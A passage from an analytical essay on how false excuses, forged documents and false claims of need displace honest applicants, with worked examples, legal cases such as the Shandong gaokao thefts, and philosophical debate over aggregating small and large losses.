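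A good candidate who loses out because they couldn't afford an editor can be harmed just as much as one who loses to a forger. Selectors have reason to offer everyone the same tools, or to ask for less writing when they learn little from it.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, employers can see credentials and work history, but have to judge other qualities from materials that applicants can polish. Some applicants can polish more easily than others, and this skill is unrelated to how well they would do the job. Once this skill varies enough among applicants with equal credentials, the hiring rule that is best for employers and applicants together depends only on credentials and work history. When it varies less, Qian and Yu would admit applicants with strong credentials directly and let some of the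 others try to qualify through written materials.

Their model assumes the credentials are genuine. If employers respond to AI-written letters by relying more on degrees and past jobs, forged degrees will win more places than they do now.

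## False excuses and false claims of need or eligibility

Leo falsely tells his university that his grandmother has died, and the university gives him another week for his coursework. Whether his lie harms other students depends on how the university turns marks into grades.

### Ten students and two top grades

Suppose ten students take the course and would earn marks of 78, 74, 71, 69, 66, 63, 60, 58, 55 and 52 if they all met the deadline. Leo would earn the 69, but the extra week raises his mark to 75.

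If the university gives a top grade for any mark of 70 or more, Leo gets one he would otherwise have missed, and the other nine students' grades don't change. If it gives top grades only to the two best marks, Leo takes one from Mina, who has 74. The student with 71 also drops a position but would not have got a top grade anyway. If the extra week had raised Leo's mark only to 73, no one would have lost a top grade to him.

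Some universities adjust marks so that every class has the same average, in which case a different student may lose out. Suppose the required average is 64.6, the average of the ten original marks. Leo's six extra marks raise it to 65.2, so the university takes 0.6 off everyone. He still gains 5.4 marks, and the other nine students lose 5.4 between them. Mina, now on 73.4, keeps her top grade if the cutoff is 70. But the student with 60, the minimum for the next grade down, drops to 59.4 and misses that grade.

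Leo could also have been honest and handed his work in late. If the penalty for a week's delay is five marks, he would have finished with 70. That would have earned him a top grade under the fixed standard, so his lie gained him only marks there. Under the rule of two top grades, Mina still lost her top grade because of his lie.

A fixed standard protects the other students only until someone uses the marks to choose between them. Suppose the department later gives two funded master's places to the students with the best coursework. Leo's 75 then beats Mina's 74, and the panel that turns her down may not know of his excuse about his grandmother.

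Even an outrageous excuse may displace nobody if there is no competition. Global News' *Serial Nova Scotia fraudster sentenced to 4.5 years in prison for forgery* describes how Alissa MacGillivary got paid bereavement leave by inventing a three-year-old daughter killed by a drunk driver. At another company, her colleagues and employer raised $3,000 for her after similar claims. They lost money, but she hadn't competed with anyone for her leave.

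### Extra time with a false diagnosis

Many exam boards give disabled candidates extra time, so a healthy student can gain minutes by faking a diagnosis. In England the usual allowance is 25%. Ofqual, the exams regulator, reports in its official statistics, *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level*, that between 16.6% and 25.5% of students had approval for it in 2024–25, though these figures don't measure cheating. Ofqual expects the upper figure to fall as more data arrives.

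*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of how extra time affects test scores. Someone who fakes a disability should expect to gain about as much as other students without one, and that gain varied between studies. In two studies of reading tests, extra time helped students with learning disabilities but not the others. In another, both groups improved at a similar rate. Students without disabilities gained more in several experiments with time limits so tight that everyone was short of time even with the extra minutes.

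The gain from extra time can also vary within a single test. One study of school mathematics found that extra time helped children without learning disabilities more than those with them on calculations and concepts, but less on written problems. When most candidates could finish in the normal time, extra time generally made no significant difference to either group. A few studies found that it lowered scores, possibly because candidates changed right answers to wrong ones.

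Cuff and colleagues give no single figure for the effect of extra time on marks. Most of the studies they reviewed were American, and most tested English or mathematics, so they are a poor guide to a GCSE in history. Ofqual's *Understanding and improving access arrangements* (2025) reports limited evidence of time pressure in England's GCSEs and A levels, though this varied between subjects and groups of students. A student who fakes a diagnosis to get extra time may gain no marks from it in an exam with little time pressure.

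Extra exam time matters most when a few marks decide who gets a university place. The Pancyprian examinations determine admission to public universities in Cyprus and Greece. Cyprus Mail's *Parents’ union allege use of false medical certificates in Pancyprian exams* (2026) reports allegations that final-year pupils at two schools in Paphos had used false certificates of learning difficulties to get an extra half-hour. The education ministry said it had received no official complaint.

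An anonymous paediatrician gave a more detailed account in Politis' *Παγκύπριες Εξετάσεις*. He said a mother had pressed him to certify her two children, and he refused because he saw no medical reason to. The next day he found the children had left his patient list, and he later heard both had got the help they wanted. He didn't claim to know who had certified them. Requests for special arrangements rose from 545 in 2020 to 642 in 2026, but as Politis points out, that doesn't prove abuse. Doctors and schools may be recognising more real difficulties.

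In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, a false diagnosis was useful mainly because it got the student a private room for the test. Washington Examiner's *The new college admissions scam* (2019) explains that William Singer, who ran the scheme, told wealthy families to have a psychologist diagnose their children with a learning disability. Test administrators provided separate rooms for such students, and Singer used these rooms to help them cheat. Price's *Invisible Victims* (2021) describes parents paying exam supervisors as well as medical providers. Federal prosecutors said that an accomplice took some of the tests for students, supplied answers or corrected papers afterwards.

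We therefore can't use the scandal to estimate how much extra time alone helps, because students hardly needed it when an accomplice corrected their answers. It is also hard to identify the applicants these students displaced, since selective American colleges consider essays, school records and much else besides test scores.

Students with real disabilities feared that the scandal would hurt them too. The Transmitter's *How the college admissions cheating scandal hurts students with disabilities* quotes families and advocates who expected colleges and testing companies to make it harder to get help. One student at Arizona State University found the news galling after all the red tape she had been through. These fears, expressed soon after the arrests, don't show that a backlash happened.

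More paperwork wouldn't necessarily stop false diagnoses, because some professionals are willing to help students get them. A student can therefore get a false diagnosis without lying. The Conversation's *U.S. college admissions scandal means more skepticism of genuine invisible disabilities* cites a study in which 14% of psychologists admitted they would lie, or at least bend the rules, to get special arrangements for a client.

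Exam boards could instead make extra time less useful to people who don't need it. Cuff and colleagues argue that exams shouldn't put candidates without extra time under much time pressure unless speed is part of what they test. If nearly everyone can do their best in the normal time, a cheat gains little from another half-hour, while a candidate who reads slowly still gets the time she needs. This protects honest candidates without asking disabled candidates for more proof.

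### Sick notes and the people who are ill

Universities say they are seeing more forged medical certificates, but they publish few counts. *Sydney University stripped 13 students of their degrees for committing fraud* (Harris, 2025) reports that the University of Sydney had seen an increase in fraud, particularly false certificates supporting requests for special consideration, the Australian term for allowances made for illness or misfortune. The university's report covered 463 cases, but these included many other kinds of misconduct.

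An adviser who helps Sydney students with appeals told Harris that the same doctor's name kept coming up on suspect certificates. Some overseas students said they had gone to whoever other students recommended as "legit". A student who believed the doctor was legitimate is not a fabricator, and if she really was ill, she may have got only what a proper certificate would have given her.

In Britain, the barrister Daniel Sokol sees growing numbers of fake sick notes, often made with Photoshop or ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *Fake sick notes ‘on the rise’ in student cheating cases* (2025) adds that websites sell them for as little as £10.99. Sokol's experience comes from advising thousands of students accused of misconduct, so it can't show how common fake notes are among students in general. Most of the fakes he sees come from students who have already cheated and want a lighter penalty.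 Leniency toward one student doesn't leave less for others, but if a fake note lets a student keep a mark he got by cheating, he may still outrank an honest student.

Universities can punish forgers heavily. Federation University's *Fake documents* warns students that they may be excluded for ten years. The University of Waterloo's *Summary of Discipline Cases* includes a student suspended for three terms over false medical documents. Another student, who submitted several altered illness forms matching quiz dates, got zero for the quizzes and lost three marks from the course. If a university grades on a curve, though, it must also regrade the class, because punishing the forger doesn't by itself restore the grades that honest students lost.

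Universities can also demand better evidence, but sick students then have to get it. Sokol says that an NHS appointment may last ten minutes, too short to explain a complicated mental health problem, and that the resulting letter may not satisfy the university. Students who can pay can get a fuller letter from a private doctor. *Delay In Submitting Medical Certificate Not Grounds To Reject Genuine Illness Claim* (Das, 2026) describes a law student in India who had to go to the Calcutta High Court after missing too many classes and submitting her medical certificate late. The court told her university to let her continue.

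Some universities have moved the other way. UNSW (2025), a university in Sydney, reported that complaints about special consideration had fallen by 23%, probably because it had introduced short extensions for minor disruptions. In October 2026, the University of Warwick was consulting on a plan to rename its self-certified extensions "evidence-free extensions". Chan (2026) explains in *Proposed key changes to Warwick self-certifications programme* that students could use four a year instead of two. Each would last three working days instead of five and cover only one assignment, while existing extensions can cover several. Students could therefore lie more often, but would gain less from each lie.

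How much proof a university should require for an extension depends partly on how it marks. Suppose that 90 ill students and ten liars ask for extensions, and that requiring a doctor's letter stops eight of the liars but also 15 of the ill students. If the university marks to a fixed standard, stopping the eight liars makes the marks more accurate but doesn't save anyone else's grade, and 15 students must finish their essays while ill. If the university ranks students against each other, stopping the liars may save the grades of up to eight honest students. But some of the 15 ill students may now lose their grades to healthy rivals, so even then the stricter rule could do more harm than good.

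### The queue for social housing

A false claim of need can keep other people waiting for a home. The Housing Act 1996 requires English councils to give "reasonable preference" to certain groups when they allocate social housing, including people who are homeless, live in overcrowded or insanitary homes, or need to move for medical or welfare reasons. Many councils sort households into bands by need, then rank them by waiting time within each band. The Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in an application.

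A man who could stay with his parents might forge a letter in which they tell him to leave. Suppose the letter puts him first in line for a one-bedroom flat instead of fifth. Flats come free when tenants die or move away, so the time between vacancies varies.

| Applicant | Moves in if he is honest | Moves in after his lie | Change in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | January | February | 1 month longer |
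| Bridget | February | March | 1 month longer |
| Carol | March | September | 6 months longer |
| Dev | September | October | 1 month longer |
| The forger | October | January | 9 months shorter |

He saves nine months, and the others lose nine between them. Carol loses six of those because she would have had the last flat before a long gap. She may spend that time in a hostel, while Ahmed, who was at the front of the queue, moves in only a month late.

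If the man had no right to social housing at all, perhaps because he hid his savings, the people behind Dev are delayed too. Dev takes the October flat, whoever would have had it must wait for the next one, and so on down the list. The delays end only when a flat comes up that nobody else is waiting for, or when someone gives up and leaves the queue. Where waiting lists are long, the council in effect has one flat fewer for as long as the man stays.

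British officials also use the term *tenancy fraud* for unlawful subletting and false claims to inherit a tenancy. The Prevention of Social Housing Fraud Act 2013 made some subletting of social homes a crime in England and Wales. A tenant who sublets may not have lied in her application, but she still deprives people on the waiting list of a flat she should have given back.

A council can prevent these delays by catching a false claim before it lets the flat. Once the tenant has moved in, the council must go through the courts to recover it, while Carol keeps waiting. To catch false claims early, the UK government's National Fraud Initiative compares councils' housing waiting lists with other public records.

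### A forged payslip for a private flat

A private landlord usually has one flat to let and several people who want it, so anyone who gets it with a forged payslip immediately displaces another applicant. Suppose the rent is £1,100 a month and the letting agent accepts the first applicant who earns at least £33,000 a year. Kieran earns £27,000 and sends a payslip showing £36,000. Amal, who earns £34,000, applies an hour later, but the flat has gone.

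Three weeks later Amal rents a similar home for £1,180 a month. Because of Kieran's lie, she has spent three more weeks searching and will pay £80 a month more, on top of whatever she paid to stay somewhere in the meantime. Carol lost six months and could do nothing but wait. But Amal's loss can also be severe if she has to leave her current home before she finds another, or if few landlords will accept her.

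Kieran's forgery took the flat from Amal only if the landlord would have refused him with his real income and his aunt as guarantor. Otherwise, he could have got the flat honestly.

### Places reserved for a group

A false eligibility claim usually displaces someone in the group that the reserved place is meant to help. In November 2026, the admissions board in Jammu and Kashmir cancelled six places at a medical college after specialists rejected the students' disability certificates. ETV Bharat's *No Blindness, Yet Certified Visually Impaired* (2026) reports that the rules reserve 4% of places for people with disabilities, who must have at least a 40% impairment. Doctors found no visual impairment in one of the six students and less than 40% in the other five.

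People with disabilities had complained about the certificates, and the board gave the six places to other applicants under the same reservation. The false certificates had displaced these applicants. The board called all six certificates fake, but investigators had not yet established who had lied, and a student with a real impairment of less than 40% might have trusted the district doctors who certified her. The next eligible student would have lost the place whether or not she knew her certificate was false.

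Hindustan Times' *Uttarakhand* describes a similar case over places reserved for dependants of people who fought for India's independence. Officials cancelled five medical admissions after finding that the certificates were fake. A journalist who says he exposed the fraud became suspicious because officials had issued several certificates in a batch during the last days of the admissions round. A forger may need to fool selectors for only a few days when they make decisions that quickly.

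It is harder to see who missed out when money is reserved for a group. In 2016 Karima Manji, a Toronto woman who is not Inuk, applied to register her twin daughters as Inuit with Nunavut Tunngavik Inc. (NTI), which keeps the official Inuit list for the Canadian territory of Nunavut. She claimed to have adopted them from Kitty Noah, an Inuk woman, but she was their birth mother, according to CTV News' *'Egregious exploitation': Toronto woman sentenced to 3 years for Inuit identity fraud*. The twins, Amira and Nadya Gill, then received education funding meant for Inuit students from two Inuit organisations.

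APTN News' *Iqaluit family pleased with 3-year sentence for Karima Manji* quotes the agreed facts, in which the payments totalled C$158,254.05 between September 2020 and March 2023. The organisations had another C$64,413 on hold for Amira in spring 2023 but never paid it. Kitty Noah's family had raised the alarm.

Manji pleaded guilty to fraud in February 2024. That June, Justice Mia Manocchio sentenced her to three years in prison, more than the 18 to 24 months the prosecution had asked for. Sarkisian reports in *Karima Manji gets 3 years in prison in Inuit identity fraud case* that Manji had already repaid C$130,000 and that the judge ordered her to repay the remaining C$28,254.05.

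Prosecutors accepted that Manji's daughters didn't know about the lie and withdrew the charges against them. The twins received money that their mother's fraud took from others, but they didn't fabricate the claim. An Inuit student who missed out because of the fraud would have a much stronger complaint against Manji than against the twins.

The judge called the Inuit of Nunavut "the true victims" and NTI an "immediate victim". Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Manji Sentenced for Defrauding Inuit Organizations* (2024) quotes the director of public prosecutions as saying that the sentence returned to Inuit students "the money and the opportunity taken from them". Neither the judge nor the director named a student who had applied for funding and not received it.

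The fraud may not have displaced any applicant. If the organisations could support every eligible student in those years, it reduced their funds without depriving any particular applicant of a grant. If they had to turn people away, the C$158,254 might have paid for several grants, and each student refused one lost far more than an even share of the money. The repayment went to an organisation that funds Inuit education, so it can help students now, but it can't give back the years a student might have spent at university if she had got a grant in 2021.

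### When relief money runs out

The first round of the US Paycheck Protection Program shows how hard it is to tell who lost out to fraud when a fund is also too small. Congress created the programme in March 2020 to lend to small firms during the pandemic, and promised to forgive the loans if the firms spent enough of the money on wages. Lenders began taking applications on 3 April, and by 16 April the programme had committed all of its $349 billion while many honest firms were still waiting.

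Fraud can't account for every honest firm that misses out on a loan. Suppose a fund can make 100 loans, and eight fraudsters apply ahead of 150 honest firms. The fraudsters get eight loans and honest firms get 92, so 58 honest firms get nothing. Without the fraud, 50 would still have got nothing because demand was so high, so the fraud displaced eight firms. If loans are made in order of application, those eight are the next in line when the money runs out.

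We can do this calculation only roughly for the real programme. In 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, identified $64 billion in potentially fraudulent loans, or 8% of the roughly $800 billion lent in total. If fraudsters took the same share of the first round, they got about $28 billion.

Congress then added $310 billion, and lending resumed on 27 April. Within about a week, the programme had made another 2.2 million loans worth more than $175 billion, a rough indication of the demand left unmet by the first round. On these figures, stopping every fraud in the first round would have met about a sixth of that demand.

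Fraud was probably less common in the first round, because many banks began by lending to customers they already knew. Some second-round loans were also fraudulent, or went to firms that hadn't applied before. But even a low rate of first-round fraud could have shut out many firms, because those still waiting mostly wanted small loans. The average loan at the start of the second round was about $79,000. If fraudsters took only 1% of the first-round money, that money could have paid for about 44,000 loans of that size.

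Honest firms also lost out to other honest firms. A café without a close relationship with a bank could end up behind the bank's regular customers. Congress had let some large restaurant chains apply, and Shake Shack borrowed $10 million, which it returned after public criticism. A café owner who missed out could reasonably complain about the rules, but Shake Shack hadn't lied to get its loan.

Many of the firms that missed out were only delayed. Lending restarted 11 days after the money ran out, and the programme still had more than $130 billion when it stopped taking applications that August. A firm that missed out in April because a fraudster was ahead of it could still get its loan in the second round, unless it had closed by then.

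## One person's large loss and many people's small losses

A café owner who missed out on a pandemic loan in April 2020 could not find out whether a fraudster had taken it. Most displaced applicants are in the same position, but a few know exactly what they lost and to whom. Psychologists call such a person an *identifiable victim*, as opposed to *statistical victims*, such as the people who will die on a dangerous road next year. In selection, though, "identifiable" covers three different situations.

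The person who loses out because of a lie is sometimes publicly known. In other cases, one specific person loses out but has not been identified. For example, the panel that hired Jon Andrewes to run a hospice may have had a clear second choice who never learned why they were rejected, and the panel's notes could identify that person. A lie can also slightly reduce each member of a group's chance of being selected, as when an ineligible person enters a random draw. Even if that person wins, no record shows who would have won instead.

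### The student whose name an impostor used

In 2004 Chen Chunxiu, a farmer's daughter from Shandong in eastern China, scored 546 out of 750 in the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam. Her score was high enough for a place at Shandong University of Technology, but another young woman from the same area took that place under Chen's name. Sixth Tone's *Shandong Investigating 242 Cases of ‘Gaokao’ Score Theft* reports that the impostor had scored 303, and that her father, a businessman, and her uncle, a local official, used their connections to arrange the swap. According to Times Higher Education's *China clamps down on gao kao identity theft* (2020), the uncle obtained Chen's exam information and forged a personal file with help from the leaders of her school.

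Caixin's *Dozens Punished Over College Identity Thefts in Eastern China* (2020) describes the next 16 years. Chen worked in a factory, waited on tables and taught in a kindergarten, believing she had failed the exam. The impostor studied for four years and got a job in a county community office. Chen discovered the truth only when filling in forms for an adult education course. The authorities punished 46 people over her case and that of Wang Lili, another Shandong woman who had lost her place to an impostor in the 1990s.

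Universities in the province had found 242 such cases when they checked their records in 2018 and 2019, and the authorities dated them to between 1999 and 2006. These victims are unusually easy to identify because an impostor needs a real student's name. The university had Chen's name on file all along, but nothing in Colin's forged reference would lead anyone to Ruth.

Even so, not all of the 242 names belong to displaced applicants. Sixth Tone reports that most of the students knew nothing about the impostors, but some had decided against university before anyone stole their scores, and a few had agreed to the arrangement. If a student had already turned down her place and the university would have offered it to the next applicant, the impostor displaced that applicant, whom nobody has named.

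The scandal changed Chinese law. The standing committee of China's legislature was already revising the criminal code, and Times Higher Education reports that impersonation wasn't in the original proposal but several members pushed for it after the public outcry. One of them, Liu Jixing, argued that stealing someone's future could do more harm than stealing money. The legislature adopted the amendment on 26 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China*. China Daily reports that the new offence carries a fine and up to three years in prison for anyone who steals another person's identity to get a college place, a job or another benefit.

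Xinhua's *China amends law for more fairness in education* (2021) adds that legislators changed the education law the following April. Impostors now lose their diplomas and any public post they hold, and can't sit the relevant national exams for two to five years.

These rules fit cases where people could name the victim. An applicant who forges a high score under his own name steals nobody's identity, so the new offence doesn't seem to cover him. He may still take a place from a student as deserving as Chen, and that student would have even less chance of finding out.

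### What forged documents cost everyone else

Forgery also harms people who have never competed with the forger. Suppose employers would pay £30,000 a year for someone with a genuine accounting diploma and £22,000 for someone without one. Twenty people appear to hold the diploma, but one of them forged it. If employers can't tell who the forger is, they will offer each person about £29,600, the average of what the 20 are worth to them. The forger gains £7,600 a year, and the 19 honest diploma holders lose £400 each, a total of £7,600. All 19 still have jobs, and none of them would guess that a forger had lowered their pay.

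Employers can protect themselves by checking certificates, but at £12 a check, a company with 400 applicants would spend £4,800 to check them all. It might check only its finalists, but by then a forger may have kept an honest applicant off the shortlist. If employers make applicants pay instead, someone who applies for 30 jobs would pay £360.

Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 certificates are forged, and a check flags 95% of the forged ones but also 2% of the genuine ones. It will flag 95 forgers and 198 honest people, so about two-thirds of those flagged will be innocent. If the employer rings the university about each of them, most of the honest applicants will only be delayed. If it quietly rejects everyone the check flags, some of the 198 will lose jobs they would have won. They will have lost as much because of other people's forgeries as Ruth lost because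 of Colin's, although no forger took their jobs.

Distrust also harms some honest applicants more than others. A recent graduate of a large university can usually have her degree confirmed within days, but a refugee whose university burned down may never be able to. If employers respond to forgery by rejecting any certificate they can't confirm, most applicants are unaffected, but the refugee is shut out completely. Students with genuine but poorly documented illnesses face the same problem when universities stop trusting sick notes.

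### When cover letters stop working as evidence

Nobody knows how many references are forged, so it is hard to measure how much forgery reduces the value of honest ones. Cover letters offer a clearer example of selectors losing confidence in a kind of document, though this is because AI makes the letters easy to write, not because of fraud.

Freelancer.com offered its AI writing tool only to workers on its more expensive membership plans, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* examines about 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, submitted between January and September 2023. Before the tool launched that April, employers were more likely to contact applicants for a private conversation if their letters closely matched the job description. After the launch, the correlation between such tailoring and these callbacks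 fell by 52%.

Workers used the tool for only about 17% of the letters they sent after the launch, yet the correlation also weakened for the other letters. Some of those may have been written with ChatGPT. But a freelancer who spent half an hour writing her own letter also got less credit for it, because employers couldn't tell it from one generated with a single click.

Employers turned instead to the platform's reputation score, which reflects a worker's past reviews, and its correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have few reviews or none. The study found no evidence of changes in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but those measures could stay the same while the work went to different people.

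The simulation by Galdin and Silbert, which models applications that take little effort to write, not fraud, shows how a harm that looks small and dispersed in the totals can consist of large losses to people nobody can identify. Once written applications told employers nothing about ability, wages fell by 5%, but employers ended up slightly better off because the lower wages made up for the weaker workers. The total benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%. But the most able fifth of workers won only 81 jobs for every 100 they would otherwise have won, and each of the other 19 was a whole job that an able person missed.

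Relying on applicants' records instead of their letters wouldn't recover much of this. Galdin and Silbert estimate that characteristics employers could observe, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Qian and Yu recommend relying on records when some applicants can polish their materials much more easily than others, and their theoretical model also includes a different loss. An employer that cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to stop asking for written materials that no longer affect whom it chooses, because the applicants do the work. In the model, the effort of producing these materials can cancel out almost everything applicants gain from being hired.

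### Whether small losses can outweigh a large one

Suppose Colin's forged reference costs Ruth £29,000. He also loses messages and books dogs in on the wrong day, which leaves each of the practice's 2,900 clients £10 worse off. Together the clients lose the same amount as Ruth, but most people would probably think she has much more to complain about than any one of them. It is harder to say whether she has more to complain about than all of them together.

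T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives a reason to put one person's large loss ahead of many people's small ones. In his theory, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small objections don't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks the station must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer's objection comes close to Jones's.

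The disagreement matters when somebody has to choose which harm to prevent. A university with £29,000 to spend on reducing the harm from fraud might fund a place for one displaced applicant, or simplify its document checks and save 2,900 applicants £10 worth of time each. Scanlon's theory favours the displaced applicant, even if ten times as many people would each save that £10 worth of time.

Most people think the number of people affected matters at least sometimes. Scanlon himself argued that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or two should save the two. He also suggested that smaller losses might count together if each was serious enough to compare with the larger one. On that view, a university could reasonably help four students who would each lose half a year before helping one who would lose a whole year.

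Such a limit is hard to place. Alastair Norcross argued this in "Comparing Harms" (1997), using a chain of cases that runs from a death down to many headaches. A similar chain for money starts with one person losing £27,000, and each step doubles the number of losers and cuts each loss by a third. Two people losing £18,000 each seems worse than one losing £27,000, and four losing £12,000 each seems worse again. After 20 steps, about a million people have lost £8 each. If every step makes things worse, this outcome must be worse than the original loss. Anyone who disagrees has to identify a step that doesn't make things worse, or deny that a series of worsening steps must end in a worse outcome.

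When the losses are financial, many people would accept the conclusion. A million losses of £8 come to about £8.5 million, which could make good more than 300 losses of £27,000. But nobody can pool a million moments of missed football to stop Jones's pain. Scanlon's limit is therefore more convincing for Jones than for the pet owners, who could in principle each give £10 to Ruth.

Other philosophers have attacked the idea that losses too small to notice don't count at all. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They later start to worry about the harm they are doing, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls end up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is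 responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, so he has done as much harm as before.

Parfit's version has a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer still acts wrongly, because he knows that he and the others together inflict great suffering.

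Forgers are in a similar position to the bandits. One forged reference doesn't noticeably change how far employers trust references, but enough of them could make honest references almost worthless. A forger can't excuse his contribution by saying that nobody would notice it.

But Glover's villagers each lose a whole lunch and Parfit's victims are each in agony, so every one of them has a serious complaint. The two examples show that small losses matter when they keep falling on the same people, but not that 2,900 people's one-off losses of £10 can together outweigh Ruth's loss. Document checks often do impose repeated losses on the same people, because somebody who applies for 30 jobs is checked 30 times.

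Parfit later argued that Scanlon should give up the rule that only individual people's objections count. One reason is that the rule can leave everyone worse off when choices are repeated. Suppose the same 1,000 people take part in 1,000 contests. In each contest, the selector can either spare one of them a loss of £1,000 or spare all of them a loss of £2. If every selector helps the person with the most at stake, and it is a different person each time, everyone avoids a £1,000 loss once but loses £2 a thousand times. They all end up £1,000 worse off than if the selectors had spared them the small losses.

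In real contests, the large losses aren't spread so evenly. The applicant who loses a job to a forger may never benefit from another selector's decision to protect her, so no one can tell her that later gains will make up for her loss. But selectors have reason to take the burden of a form or a check seriously, even when it looks trivial, because their applicants probably face similar burdens elsewhere.

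### One lost place or fifty lost chances

Small chances raise a different problem from small sums of money. Suppose a charitable trust gives one £10,000 bursary each year. In the first year it ranks the applicants, and a fabricator with a forged transcript beats Hamid, who would otherwise have come first. In the second year it plans to draw lots among 50 equally good applicants, but anyone with proof of a family emergency gets the bursary without a draw. A fabricator who wouldn't have qualified honestly forges that proof, so the trust cancels the draw. Hamid lost a bursary he was certain to get, while the 50 applicants each lost a 2% chance of getting one. Their losses also add up to one bursary.

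Before the decision, Hamid stands to lose £10,000, while a 2% chance of £10,000 is worth £200 on average. Some philosophers would judge people's complaints by what they stand to lose at this point. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick argues that we should ask what each person could object to in advance, given the risks they face. This helps to explain why it can be right to vaccinate a million children even though the vaccine will kill one of them. Each child has good reason to accept a tiny risk in exchange for protection from the disease.

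Scanlon, by contrast, thought in 1998 that the strength of an objection depends on how bad the burden is for whoever ends up bearing it, and that the objection shouldn't be discounted because any given person is unlikely to be the one. On that view, the loss of a £10,000 bursary counts fully in both years.

The vaccine example doesn't help justify either forgery. Unlike the children, the 50 applicants get nothing in return for their risk, so each of them could reject a principle that allowed the forgery, even with only £200 at stake. Frick's approach might make the second forgery seem less serious, but doesn't make it acceptable.

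The second forgery also does not seem much less serious once it happens often. If a forger spoils one such draw at each of a thousand trusts, a thousand bursaries go to forgers instead of honest applicants, just as if each trust had ranked its applicants and rejected someone like Hamid. Parfit listed ignoring small chances among the mistakes people make in moral mathematics, because a small chance can matter a great deal when many people face it or one person faces it many times. An applicant who enters 50 honest draws at these odds has about a 64% chance of winning at least one, but no chance if forgers spoil them all.

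The comparison with £200 no longer holds after the decision, because none of the 50 applicants ends up £200 worse off, whereas each of Colin's clients does lose £10. Suppose the trust's clerk had already drawn ticket 31 and sealed it in an envelope when the forged proof arrived. The holder of ticket 31 has lost £10,000, as Hamid did, though she doesn't know it. The other 49 have lost nothing, because they would have got nothing anyway.

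If the clerk hadn't yet drawn a ticket, there may be no truth about who would have won. On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, it is false of each applicant that she would have won, although it is true that one of them would have. Robert Stalnaker's rival theory allows that, for each applicant, the claim that she would have won is neither true nor false. On both theories, the fabricator has a bursary that an honest applicant would have had. It would be strange if his forgery were less serious just because the clerk hadn't drawn the ticket.

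The two cases do differ in what the trust owes people. In the first year, its rules gave the bursary to the best applicant, so Hamid had a claim to the bursary itself. In the second year, each applicant had a claim only to a fair draw. If the trust discovers the forgery in time, it can meet that claim by holding the draw, and the 49 applicants who lose will have no complaint. Hamid would still have a complaint if the trust offered him a 2% chance of the bursary.

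### Whether the difference is only a feeling

Some people may sympathise more with Hamid than with the 50 applicants simply because he is easier to picture. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested whether it matters that a victim is already a definite person, even if nobody knows anything about them.

In their first experiment, students at Carnegie Mellon University each started with $10, and half of them lost it by drawing a card. The others could then each give some of their money to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and some drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave an average of $3.42, and about 46% of them gave at least half their money. The others gave an average of $2.12, and 19% gave at least half.

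The second experiment took place in Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centres, among other places. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation towards a house for a poor family. The letter described four families without naming them. Some people read that the charity had already chosen one of the four, and others that it was going to choose one, but neither group was told which. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it hadn't, and 70% of the first group gave something, compared with 57% of the second.

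This resembles the difference between ticket 31 in its envelope and a ticket the clerk hasn't drawn. In both experiments, people gave more to a stranger who had already been picked than to one whom chance or a charity had yet to pick, although the need was the same. If that result is reliable, some of the extra sympathy for a loser who has already been determined doesn't depend on how much she lost. But the samples were small, and the second experiment's result was only just statistically significant.

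Later attempts to repeat related research have gone badly. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic in which people gave more after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about hunger. Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the experiment in 2024. Their margin of error allowed for an effect explaining at most 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before anyone knows the results.

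Maier and colleagues compared a named girl with statistics, and didn't repeat the 2003 experiments, in which nobody had a name. Their result doesn't refute the earlier finding about definite strangers, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on that finding. It also makes it harder to dismiss Hamid's stronger claim as an emotional bias, since the bias may be weak or may not exist. His claim is based on the trust's rules, under which he would have received the bursary whether or not anyone had heard of him.

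Chinese readers may not have needed a named victim to be angry about Shandong. BloombergQuint's *Chinese College Entrance Exam Scandal Sparks National Outrage* reports view counts for two hashtags on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. One, about the province publishing details of two cases, including Chen's, had 36 million views. The other, which named no victims and was only about 242 people having stolen identities to get diplomas, had 590 million, though it may have had longer to spread.

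## What the law offers a displaced applicant

Suppose Ruth finds out that Colin forged his reference and wants to sue him for the salary she lost. She must show that she legally counts as one of his victims, that she would have got the job if he hadn't lied, and how much the job was worth to her. Few applicants in her position could show all three. The most useful precedent for her comes from a dispute over unpaid property tax in Chicago.

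### Whether a rival counts as a victim

Colin lied to the manager, and Ruth never saw the reference. In American common law, a fraud claim traditionally belongs to the person who received the lie and relied on it.

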